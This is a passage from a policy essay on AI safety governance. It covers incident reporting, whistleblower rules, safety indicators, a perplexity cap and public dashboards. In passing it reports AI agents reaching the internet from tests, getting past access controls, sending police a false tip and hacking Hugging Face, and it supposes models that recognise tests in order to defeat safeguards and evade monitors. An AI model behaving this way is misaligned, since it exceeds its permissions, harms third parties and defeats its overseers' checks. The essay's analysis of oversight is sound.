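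Choosing which agency should receive the reports is harder. Kolt and colleagues want one that can keep information confidential, understand it, act on it and stay impartial. Few agencies can do all four. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic. One way around this is to split the reports, sending those on biological risks to a biosecurity agency and those on hacking to a cybersecurity agency. But if an incident involved both, each agency might receive only part of the information.

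How soon a regulator hears about an incident depends less on the length of the reporting deadline than on when it starts to run. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an ordinary critical incident and 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. The false police tip shows the problem with counting from discovery. The model sent it on 18 July, Anthropic noticed in late September and the police heard in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by two months, compared with a week or two at most for a strict reporting deadline.

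Companies can miss their own incidents because the volume of activity is so large. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. In the cases it found, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them access. A regulator might therefore ask companies how often they search their logs, as well as what they have found.

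A more detailed report is more useful but takes longer to prepare. An investigator wants to know what instructions the agent had, which tools it used, what permissions it held and whether a person approved any of its actions. A proposal called SAFE, supported by more than 120 organisations, lists nine categories of evidence that companies would have to keep after an incident. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* points out that such a list also determines which incidents an institution can see, because nobody can reconstruct an event from records that nobody kept. A company can't assemble all this in a day, so it would be sensible to ask for a few paragraphs immediately and the full account some weeks later.

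Kolt and colleagues propose different levels of confidentiality for different readers. Only the government would see details of how a company trains its models. Other developers and approved independent experts would see information about risks and safeguards, with the company's name removed where necessary. For example, they might learn that an agent had got round a particular type of access control, but not see the model's design or training data. Kolt and colleagues admit that these categories can overlap, since a new method of controlling a model can be both a safeguard and a trade secret.

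Reported incidents also need to be investigated. OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The investigations after recent incidents were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions unanswered. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and serious near misses, rules on what data companies must preserve, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and follow-up checks that the company has fixed the fault. It would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This last change would affect the 2026 record most, since much of the trouble happened before release.

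### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

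The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics still report to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA staff remove anything that identifies the writer before sharing a report. As TinyFish notes, NASA also returns proof of filing.

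If the FAA later finds that a pilot with that proof broke a rule, it will generally waive the fine or suspension, provided that the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot filed within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it. So pilots have a selfish reason to report as well as a professional one, and they also benefit from safer airspace because they fly in it themselves.

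AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work. The FAA can waive penalties for pilots who report because it imposes those penalties. A regulator that relies on voluntary requests has none to waive, and it can't control the penalties that worry AI companies, which come from courts, state prosecutors and customers. Anonymity is also much harder to preserve among a dozen developers than among hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report about an unusually capable model might identify its maker even if it left out the name.

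There is also no obvious equivalent of NASA. NIST is probably the closest, since it has technical staff and does not punish companies. But the October practices provide for sharing reports with the NSA as well, and under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. A developer that reports a problem may therefore be reporting it to an agency with some influence over its next launch.

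Aviation's voluntary system also supplements a compulsory one. Airlines must report accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates them. The confidential channel collects reports of smaller mistakes that the compulsory system would not capture. A country that copied only the confidential channel would leave out the part that deals with disasters.

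### Concerns from staff

Pilots can report safety concerns to NASA without asking their airline. The nearest equivalent in AI is an employee who goes directly to the regulator. In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI executives did dismiss early safety warnings, as The New York Times reported, people inside the company had useful information well before there was any incident to report. The regulator would probably not have received that information through a channel that depended on those executives.

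California's law gives such employees some protection, but less than its reputation suggests. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, employees are protected only if they believe in good faith that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer may be right to worry that a test environment is badly sealed but unable to show either. If the state thought the actual break-in fell below its threshold for incidents, an employee who had predicted it could hardly be sure of protection.

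The Assembly's analysis also records that legislators removed contractors from the protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics objected to these late amendments. The omission looks worse after the events of 2026, because all four cases that Anthropic found in its transcripts happened in tests built by the same outside partner. That partner's staff may have been among the people best placed to spot the setup error.

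A better rule would protect anyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, and would cover any safety concern they reasonably believe. The regulator would receive some mistaken reports and a few from people with a grudge, and would need staff to sort through them. That seems worthwhile, since the regulator would also learn of problems that neither outsiders nor a company's managers are likely to report.

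### Why companies hold back

Legal liability is probably the strongest reason for a company to stay quiet. OpenAI apparently did not have to report the Hugging Face hack to California. The state's attorney general still opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, while federal regulators were reportedly stepping up a wider inquiry of their own (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, arguing that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit may well be justified, but any company lawyer who reads about it will hesitate to approve a frank account of what engineers knew and when.

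The usual answer is a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use a good-faith report against the company that made it. GovAI recommends trying this. The promise should cover the report but not the underlying harm, or a company could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it. A safe harbour also needs a law to establish it, and Kolt and colleagues accordingly list safe harbours among the tools of compulsory reporting. This is a problem for dialogue-based governance, because a regulator that has only asked for reports cannot offer the protection that would best encourage them.

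In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit, said that companies taking part in a reporting system would have evidence that they had acted responsibly if they were sued. Thierer told the same outlet that reporting could invite lawsuits. Both can be right, because a company that learned from other people's incidents and fixed its own systems would look good in court, while the first company to describe a serious failure would mostly be giving evidence to the people suing it.

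Companies may also worry that reporting will damage their reputation. When Anthropic searched its records and published the embarrassing behaviour it found, the headlines were about a chatbot sending the police a fake murder tip, while a rival that never looked got no headlines. Removing companies' names before sharing reports with competitors helps a little, but not when the victim is a police department. Making reports routine would help more. Journalists do not treat every pilot's report of a mistake as a scandal, partly because there are so many of them. Responsible companies also have an interest in good records, as Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government. Without such records, the public will blame the whole industry for the harm done by its most careless member.

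Another obstacle is that no developer wants to be the only one reporting, though each might be willing to report if its rivals did. Kolt and colleagues suggest reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit at the start and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. Reciprocity should work best on companies that expect to learn something, and less well on a leading developer that thinks its rivals are months behind and have little to teach it.

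Companies already share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and capabilities of concern. How they use it is unclear. An arrangement like this might prevent the AI equivalent of the TWA crash, but it does not give the regulator any new information.

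### Mandatory reporting with voluntary conduct

Much of this supports a compromise in which the law requires developers to report but leaves them free to decide how to make their models safe. A regulator may not know enough to tell a company how to contain an agent, but it can still require the company to report when an agent has escaped. Requiring every developer to report also solves the problem of rivals staying silent and makes it less embarrassing to report first. The same law can also create a safe harbour.

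SB 53 comes close to this model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later rules. By that standard, the law fell short when the Hugging Face breach, one of the most informative incidents of the year, led to no mandatory report. The reporting threshold was too high, but a legislature can lower it without prescribing how companies train their models.

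People who accept the compromise disagree about which events the duty to report should cover. Gailmard and colleagues would limit it at first to a narrow set of severe events and leave lesser ones to voluntary reports. Jeanmarie similarly would require reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but keep reports of near misses voluntary. GovAI would require reports of near misses too.

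The argument for a narrow duty is that a broad or vague one produces bad information. Companies might send in thousands of trivial reports to be safe, or have lawyers write each one to say as little as possible. Thierer makes a version of this objection, and it has some force, because agents often run into access restrictions and most of these events are insignificant. However, a narrow duty would have missed nearly everything in the 2026 record, including the visa applications, the false tip and probably Hugging Face. A reasonable middle course would require developers to report near misses only when an agent got past at least one safeguard or reached a system outside the company. They could report the rest voluntarily and anonymously.

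A more serious difficulty, which Kolt and colleagues raise briefly, is that a company that has to report what its tests find, but does not have to run them, has a reason to test less. The same applies to searching old logs. Anthropic would have had much less to disclose in October if it hadn't searched them. So developers' conduct cannot remain entirely voluntary. At a minimum, the law would have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do, check those records regularly and tell the regulator how they check. It would also need to penalize deliberately false reports, as Kolt and colleagues recommend. These rules would be binding, but developers could still choose their own training methods, safeguards and release dates.

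## Choosing measures of progress

Even a hundred safety reports will not settle whether the industry is safer than it was last year. To judge that, a regulator needs indicators, and there are four main kinds:

- Effort indicators cover what a company puts in, such as money or staff.
- Process indicators cover the steps it takes, such as the share of models it assesses before release.
- Output indicators cover what those steps produce, such as the number of faults fixed.
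- Outcome indicators cover what happens in the world, above all how much harm the models do.

Effort is the easiest to measure but the least informative, since a developer can double its official safety budget just by relabelling some engineers as safety staff. The regulator cares about harm, but harm is slow to appear and has many causes. For example, losses from AI-assisted fraud may fall because banks improved their checks.

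Some useful figures fit none of these categories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures the company now publishes: how much of its AI research AI does, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Oversight is a process measure, and computing power is a kind of effort. But the share of research done by AI measures the hazard rather than how well anyone is handling it. A regulator needs to know this too, because safeguards that were good enough for last year's models may not be for this year's.

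### What makes an indicator usable

An indicator is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. The doubt about Larkfield's fall from 40 to 16 per 10,000 test tasks was about validity. An indicator is reliable if measuring the same thing again gives roughly the same number. Chance alone would typically move a count of 40 by about six between runs. If each company ran the 10,000 tasks once, Larkfield's fall is too large to be due to chance, but the fourth company's change from 44 to 39 could easily be.

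The figures are comparable because the Office chose the tasks. If the companies had chosen their own, the one with the easiest tasks would have looked safest. Readers can judge the 16 by comparing it with the baseline of 40, and because the figures are rates per 10,000 tasks, a company doesn't look worse just because it tests more.

The type of measure also matters, because halving a count has a clear meaning but a 20% improvement in a test score may not. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, since a small increase in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any.

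Indicators also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. The best model at the time scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there was almost no room left to improve. A regulator that built a five-year plan around MMLU would have needed a new indicator before the plan ended.

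The last requirement is resistance to gaming: a company should find it hard to improve the number without improving safety.

### Five candidates

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has suggested measuring the time from the discovery of a harm to its correction. This output indicator is easy to understand, suits almost any kind of harm, and rewards companies for fixing things. However, because it starts at discovery, a company that never looks for problems will score well. As the false police tip showed, a regulator should also ask for the time from the event to its discovery. An average that leaves out unfixed faults can also mislead. A company that fixes nine faults in ten days each and leaves the hardest one open for 200 days would report an average of ten days. The share of all known faults fixed within 30 days, along with the age of the oldest open one, would be much harder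 to manipulate.

Incidents per million hours of use is an outcome indicator that adjusts for how much the models are used. If incidents double while use triples, the models have become safer per hour, but total harm has still risen, and the regulator should publish that too. However, hours of use aren't always comparable. One person can run a hundred agents at once, and an hour of recipe suggestions carries less risk than an hour of an agent working on a company's servers. A developer could therefore lower its rate by attracting a lot of harmless chat. Many of the incidents in 2026 also happened in testing, which might not count as use. A better measure would be incidents per million agent actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace, including actions during testing and internal use.

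The share of releases that come with a report on their safety tests is a process indicator, and the easiest of the five to check. But it will reach 100% quickly and then stop being useful, because a thin report counts as much as a thorough one. Companies can also keep a new model out of the count by calling it an update. The regulator would have to define what counts as a release, require the report to appear no later than the model, and score a sample of reports for quality.

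Outside tests of safeguards come closest to measuring safety itself. A typical test might record how many hours skilled testers need to make a model give forbidden help. But testers improve too, so the hours can fall even when the safeguards have got better. Repeating an old test alongside a new one would help to separate the two effects. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Outsiders may also be unable to publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

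An advantage of measuring the share of audit findings closed is that an auditor, not the company, lists the problems. But a company that closes 19 of 20 findings may have left the only serious one open, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may write findings that are easy to close. The auditor should confirm each closure, and the regulator should list overdue serious findings separately.

If a regulator could use only two of these measures, outside tests and correction times would probably be the best pair. The company controls much of the information used to calculate correction times but has less control over outside tests.

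### When better detection looks like worse safety

Any indicator that counts incidents depends on how many of them somebody notices. Suppose that a developer improves both its models and its monitoring over a year:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 200 | 150 |
| Share detected | 20% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 90 |
| Incidents nobody noticed | 160 | 60 |

There were a quarter fewer incidents, and the number that went unnoticed fell by more than half. But the regulator sees only the third row, where reported incidents more than doubled. Taken at face value, that increase might lead a review to issue a warning or start escalation. If the developer had left its monitoring alone, it would have reported 30 incidents and looked better. Its rivals would learn from this not to improve their own monitoring.

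The regulator needs to estimate the detection rate. One way is to plant harmless imitation incidents in the company's logs and count how many its monitors catch. If they catch 20 out of 100 in the first year and the company reports 40 real incidents, the estimated true total is 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. If they catch 60 out of 100 in the second year and the company reports 90, the estimate is 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150.

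A hundred imitations would not be enough, though. Allowing for chance, the true total could be about 140 to 330 in the first year and about 130 to 180 in the second, so the ranges overlap. The regulator would know that the rise from 40 to 90 did not prove a decline, but could not be sure of an improvement. With a thousand imitations, the ranges would shrink to roughly 180 to 230 and 140 to 160, and would no longer overlap.

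Imitations may also be easier to spot than real incidents. As a check, an outside team could search the same logs independently. If it found 50 real incidents in the second year and the company had already caught 30 of them, that would again suggest a detection rate of 60%. But both teams will tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, so this method overstates the detection rate and understates the true total. Unlike the error from a small sample, this bias won't go away with more searching.

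### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. The usual wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure and the goal move together while people pursue the goal for its own sake. Once the measure becomes a target, people have a reason to look for ways to improve it without advancing the goal, and some of these take less effort.

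Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood documented this in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), a study of targets in English health care. From 2001 to 2005 the government rated hospitals and ambulance services from zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets, and managers of badly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved a great deal. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004.

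Some of the reported improvement was misleading. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their response times. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the time did not count towards the four-hour target. An eye hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically.

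They also describe a ratchet effect, in which managers hold back because a good result this year will mean a tougher target next year. The Model Safety Office created a version of this problem when it asked each company to halve its own baseline. A company that expected the rule had a reason to make its starting figure as bad as possible.

AI developers can also game a test by accident if engineers keep adjusting a model until it recognises the test. Bevan and Hood's remedies, such as better audits and less predictable measurement, should help with this too. The Office could keep some of its test tasks secret and change them every quarter, but outsiders would then find its figures harder to check.

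### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about an indicator of model capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The article included OpenAI's own figures, which developers normally keep secret.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures only the first stage. It starts from the pretraining loss, which is the model's average surprise at text it has not seen before:

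loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of either mean better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

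Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity can serve as an early warning before anyone has thought of a test for them. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

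Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman also presented perplexity as a way to further the Joint Commitment.

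Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the most important being that it misses reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

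| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet similarly have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers would shift their effort to whatever the cap didn't restrict.

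Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an account from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that perplexity is easy to game, since a company can change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and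 it isn't always clear what counts as a trick. For example, a company might have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens.

Token splitting also makes it hard to compare companies. If a model's total prediction error on a word is 2, its average error per token is 1 when the word has two tokens and 0.5 when it has four. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing per-token averages would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any limit. A neutral body could probably fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing its total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily.

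They worry more that, while a limit is in force, researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly. They would still support the proposal if a reasonable third party were in charge, because it would gain some time and the companies could amend the standard as its faults appeared. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures.

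On this evidence, perplexity should be among the published indicators but should not be the sole basis for a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes a good case for publishing it even if nobody can yet use it to compare companies, because the trend within one company is informative. At OpenAI, for instance, pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then rapidly afterwards. Two rivals also released such sensitive data within a fortnight without any law requiring it, which is encouraging for dialogue-based governance. But neither company has had much reason to distort these figures, because nothing yet depends on them, and by Goodhart's law that could change if a limit were based on them.

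The exchange also weakened the case for an older indicator, training compute. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A new company with equally efficient methods could build a leading model and stay below that threshold.

### Rare and severe harm

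The harms that worry people most, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, have not happened, so regulators can't measure progress by counting them. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, a regulator would need about 300 years without one, and the models would have changed completely by then. At the same confidence level, three years without a catastrophe would show only that the yearly chance is no higher than 63%.

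Near misses are more common, but they are a good guide only if they have the same causes as disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But the rate of slips and falls had little bearing on whether a tower full of fuel would overflow. Similarly, if fewer agents filled in forms without permission, the risk of loss of control might be lower, but we would learn very little about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

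Another approach is to measure each safeguard separately. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, each fails once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But a model that could recognise all three tests might pass each of them and then defeat all three safeguards at once, so the chance could be closer to one in a hundred. Nobody can currently measure well how much the failures overlap.

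So no current indicator directly measures the risk of rare, severe harm. The nearest substitutes are probably tests of whether a model could cause such harm and whether it could evade the people monitoring it. This is one reason to take Kaplan's list seriously. Both kinds of test are better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out, since testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has.

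Process measures, such as the share of models a company assesses before release, are still worth having as long as people treat a bad result as stronger evidence than a good one. Assessing every model is only weak evidence that the models are safe, because the assessments may be poor. But if a company assesses only 60% of its models, it has released the other 40% without knowing what they can do, and a regulator can act on that immediately.

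## Publishing the results on a dashboard

Developers already publish a system card, a long document describing their safety tests, with most major releases. But each company chooses which tests to describe and when to publish, so someone comparing two companies' agents may find two documents, written months apart, about different tests.

A dashboard removes most of that choice, because every company reports the same indicators for the same dates. A system card has room for much more detail, but it can look complete even when it leaves out a bad result. On a dashboard, readers can see that a result is missing because its box is empty, and they may ask about it.

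### How publication might change conduct

Publishing a figure does not by itself make a model safer. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen American and international disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. The information was frequently incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

The Transparency Policy Project, which the three authors direct, describes two steps that have to happen instead. First, people who see the new facts change their behaviour, for example by buying a different product. Then the company that disclosed the facts notices and responds to stay competitive. Both steps depend on the information becoming part of everyday decisions. A shopper has to look at the label while choosing, and the manufacturer has to connect a fall in sales to the label.

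A dashboard for AI could work through at least five groups of readers, and the chain can break in a different place for each.

| Readers | What they might do | How the company would feel it | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Switch to a safer model | Lost sales | Many choose on quality and price, or use whatever their employer bought |
| Investors | Question the board or sell shares | More expensive capital | Bad figures may not predict fines, lawsuits or lost sales |
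| Staff | Leave, or turn down a job | Harder recruitment | Changing jobs is costly, and rivals may be no better |
| Public buyers | Reject bids that miss a set standard | A lost contract, with a stated reason | The buyer may care more about having the most capable model |
| Rival managers | Try not to come last | Embarrassment | It may be easier to improve the figure than the model |

Procurement looks like the most dependable way for a dashboard to influence companies. Once a health service writes a minimum figure into its tenders, its staff have to look at the dashboard, and a losing bidder knows exactly why it lost. Rivalry between companies takes the fewest steps, since it doesn't require the public to read the dashboard. A little evidence suggests that rivalry works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and so is not a neutral witness, told Axios in *AI companies retreat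 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute's scorecard was affecting discussions inside companies.

Ordinary customers are harder to reach, and where they see the information matters a lot. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Adding a prominent warning for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning were less likely to get a second. The equivalent for AI might be a warning in the menu where a business customer selects a model, since very few customers would visit a regulator's website first.

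### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

The most influential evidence for simple public grades also comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. The county responded by requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the inspection results.

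Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose by about 5%. They also reported that restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, although hygiene scores had not affected revenue before, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The last finding was the most important because more lenient inspectors might have raised the scores, but leniency would not have reduced hospital admissions.

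Jin and Leslie estimated the effect on health by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. In 1998, food-related hospital admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere. They also looked at digestive disorders unrelated to food, which hygiene grades should not affect. If those had also fallen in Los Angeles, cleaner kitchens would probably not have been the explanation.

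The finding was influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York and South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades, and Fung and colleagues used Los Angeles as their model of good disclosure. But nobody re-examined the health result for nearly 15 years.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined Jin and Leslie's Los Angeles study after a problem with their own experiment. They had designed a grading system for Seattle and planned to test it with hospital admissions, but admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They wondered why Los Angeles had been different. Jin and Leslie had used admissions from 1995 to 1999, so Ho and colleagues obtained records going back to 1983, along with separate reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

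The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state in the years before grading began, and public health investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. The outbreak was already fading when the cards went up. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants at all, yet its salmonella rate fell at least as far:

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
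|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to southern counties whose grading policies had not changed. They found practically the same "effect" there.

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the statistical model. It gave food-related and other digestive admissions separate trends in Los Angeles but a single shared trend in the comparison area. Elsewhere in southern California, food-related admissions had fallen while the others had risen, so averaging the two hid the fall and made Los Angeles look exceptional. With southern California as the comparison, the original model gave a drop of about 24%. With separate trends, it gave a rise of 2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the whole state as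 the comparison, the corrected model still showed a smaller drop, but this was no longer statistically significant when they added campylobacter, a very common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They agreed that Los Angeles had done no better than the rest of southern California, but said it had done better than central and northern California, and suggested that grading might have had effects outside the county. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reported that adding just two earlier years of data removed the evidence of any effect.

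Ho and colleagues make the stronger case, mainly because of Orange County, but they did not show that grading fails. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that sounder study designs could miss even a substantial benefit. They also did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue. So there is decent evidence that the grades changed inspection results and where people spent their money, but no good evidence either way on whether fewer people got sick.

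An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it launches a dashboard in 2027, after the well-publicised break-ins of 2026, and incidents fall by a third. Developers might have fixed those faults anyway. To judge the dashboard's effect, the regulator would need several years of earlier records. It would also need a comparison group, and there would be none if every leading developer joined on the same day. Starting different indicators on different dates would help a little. Even so, with a handful of companies and perhaps a few dozen serious incidents a year, the regulator might never be able to prove that publication reduced harm.

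### The nearest equivalents for AI

Three projects publish information about AI companies in a common format. None is a full dashboard, and no government requires companies to take part.

The first is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which began in February 2025 to monitor a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 agreed. Organisations answer structured questions about the code's eleven actions, which include assessing risks and reporting incidents. The first round produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version, aimed partly at smaller firms.

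By the end of November the OECD had published 35 reports in 2026. The organisations that filed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. No report was listed under the name of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Amazon. Mistral and Amazon were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026).

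The OECD publishes organisations' answers in full without reviewing or verifying them, and tells organisations to leave out confidential information. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that companies benefited from the exercise, both internally and in their dealings with outsiders. That may well be true, since writing down who is responsible for what can expose gaps. But readers cannot compare results using prose answers about policies.

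The second project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, does give scores. Researchers at Stanford and other universities award companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the best of ten companies scored 54 in the first edition, in 2023. The average was 37 that year, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025.

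The 17-point fall in 2025 partly reflects some companies becoming more secretive, but the index and the set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team replaced some indicators, made others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. A regulator that needs to update its indicators could separate changes in company behaviour from these other changes by scoring the same companies on both the old and new versions for a year.

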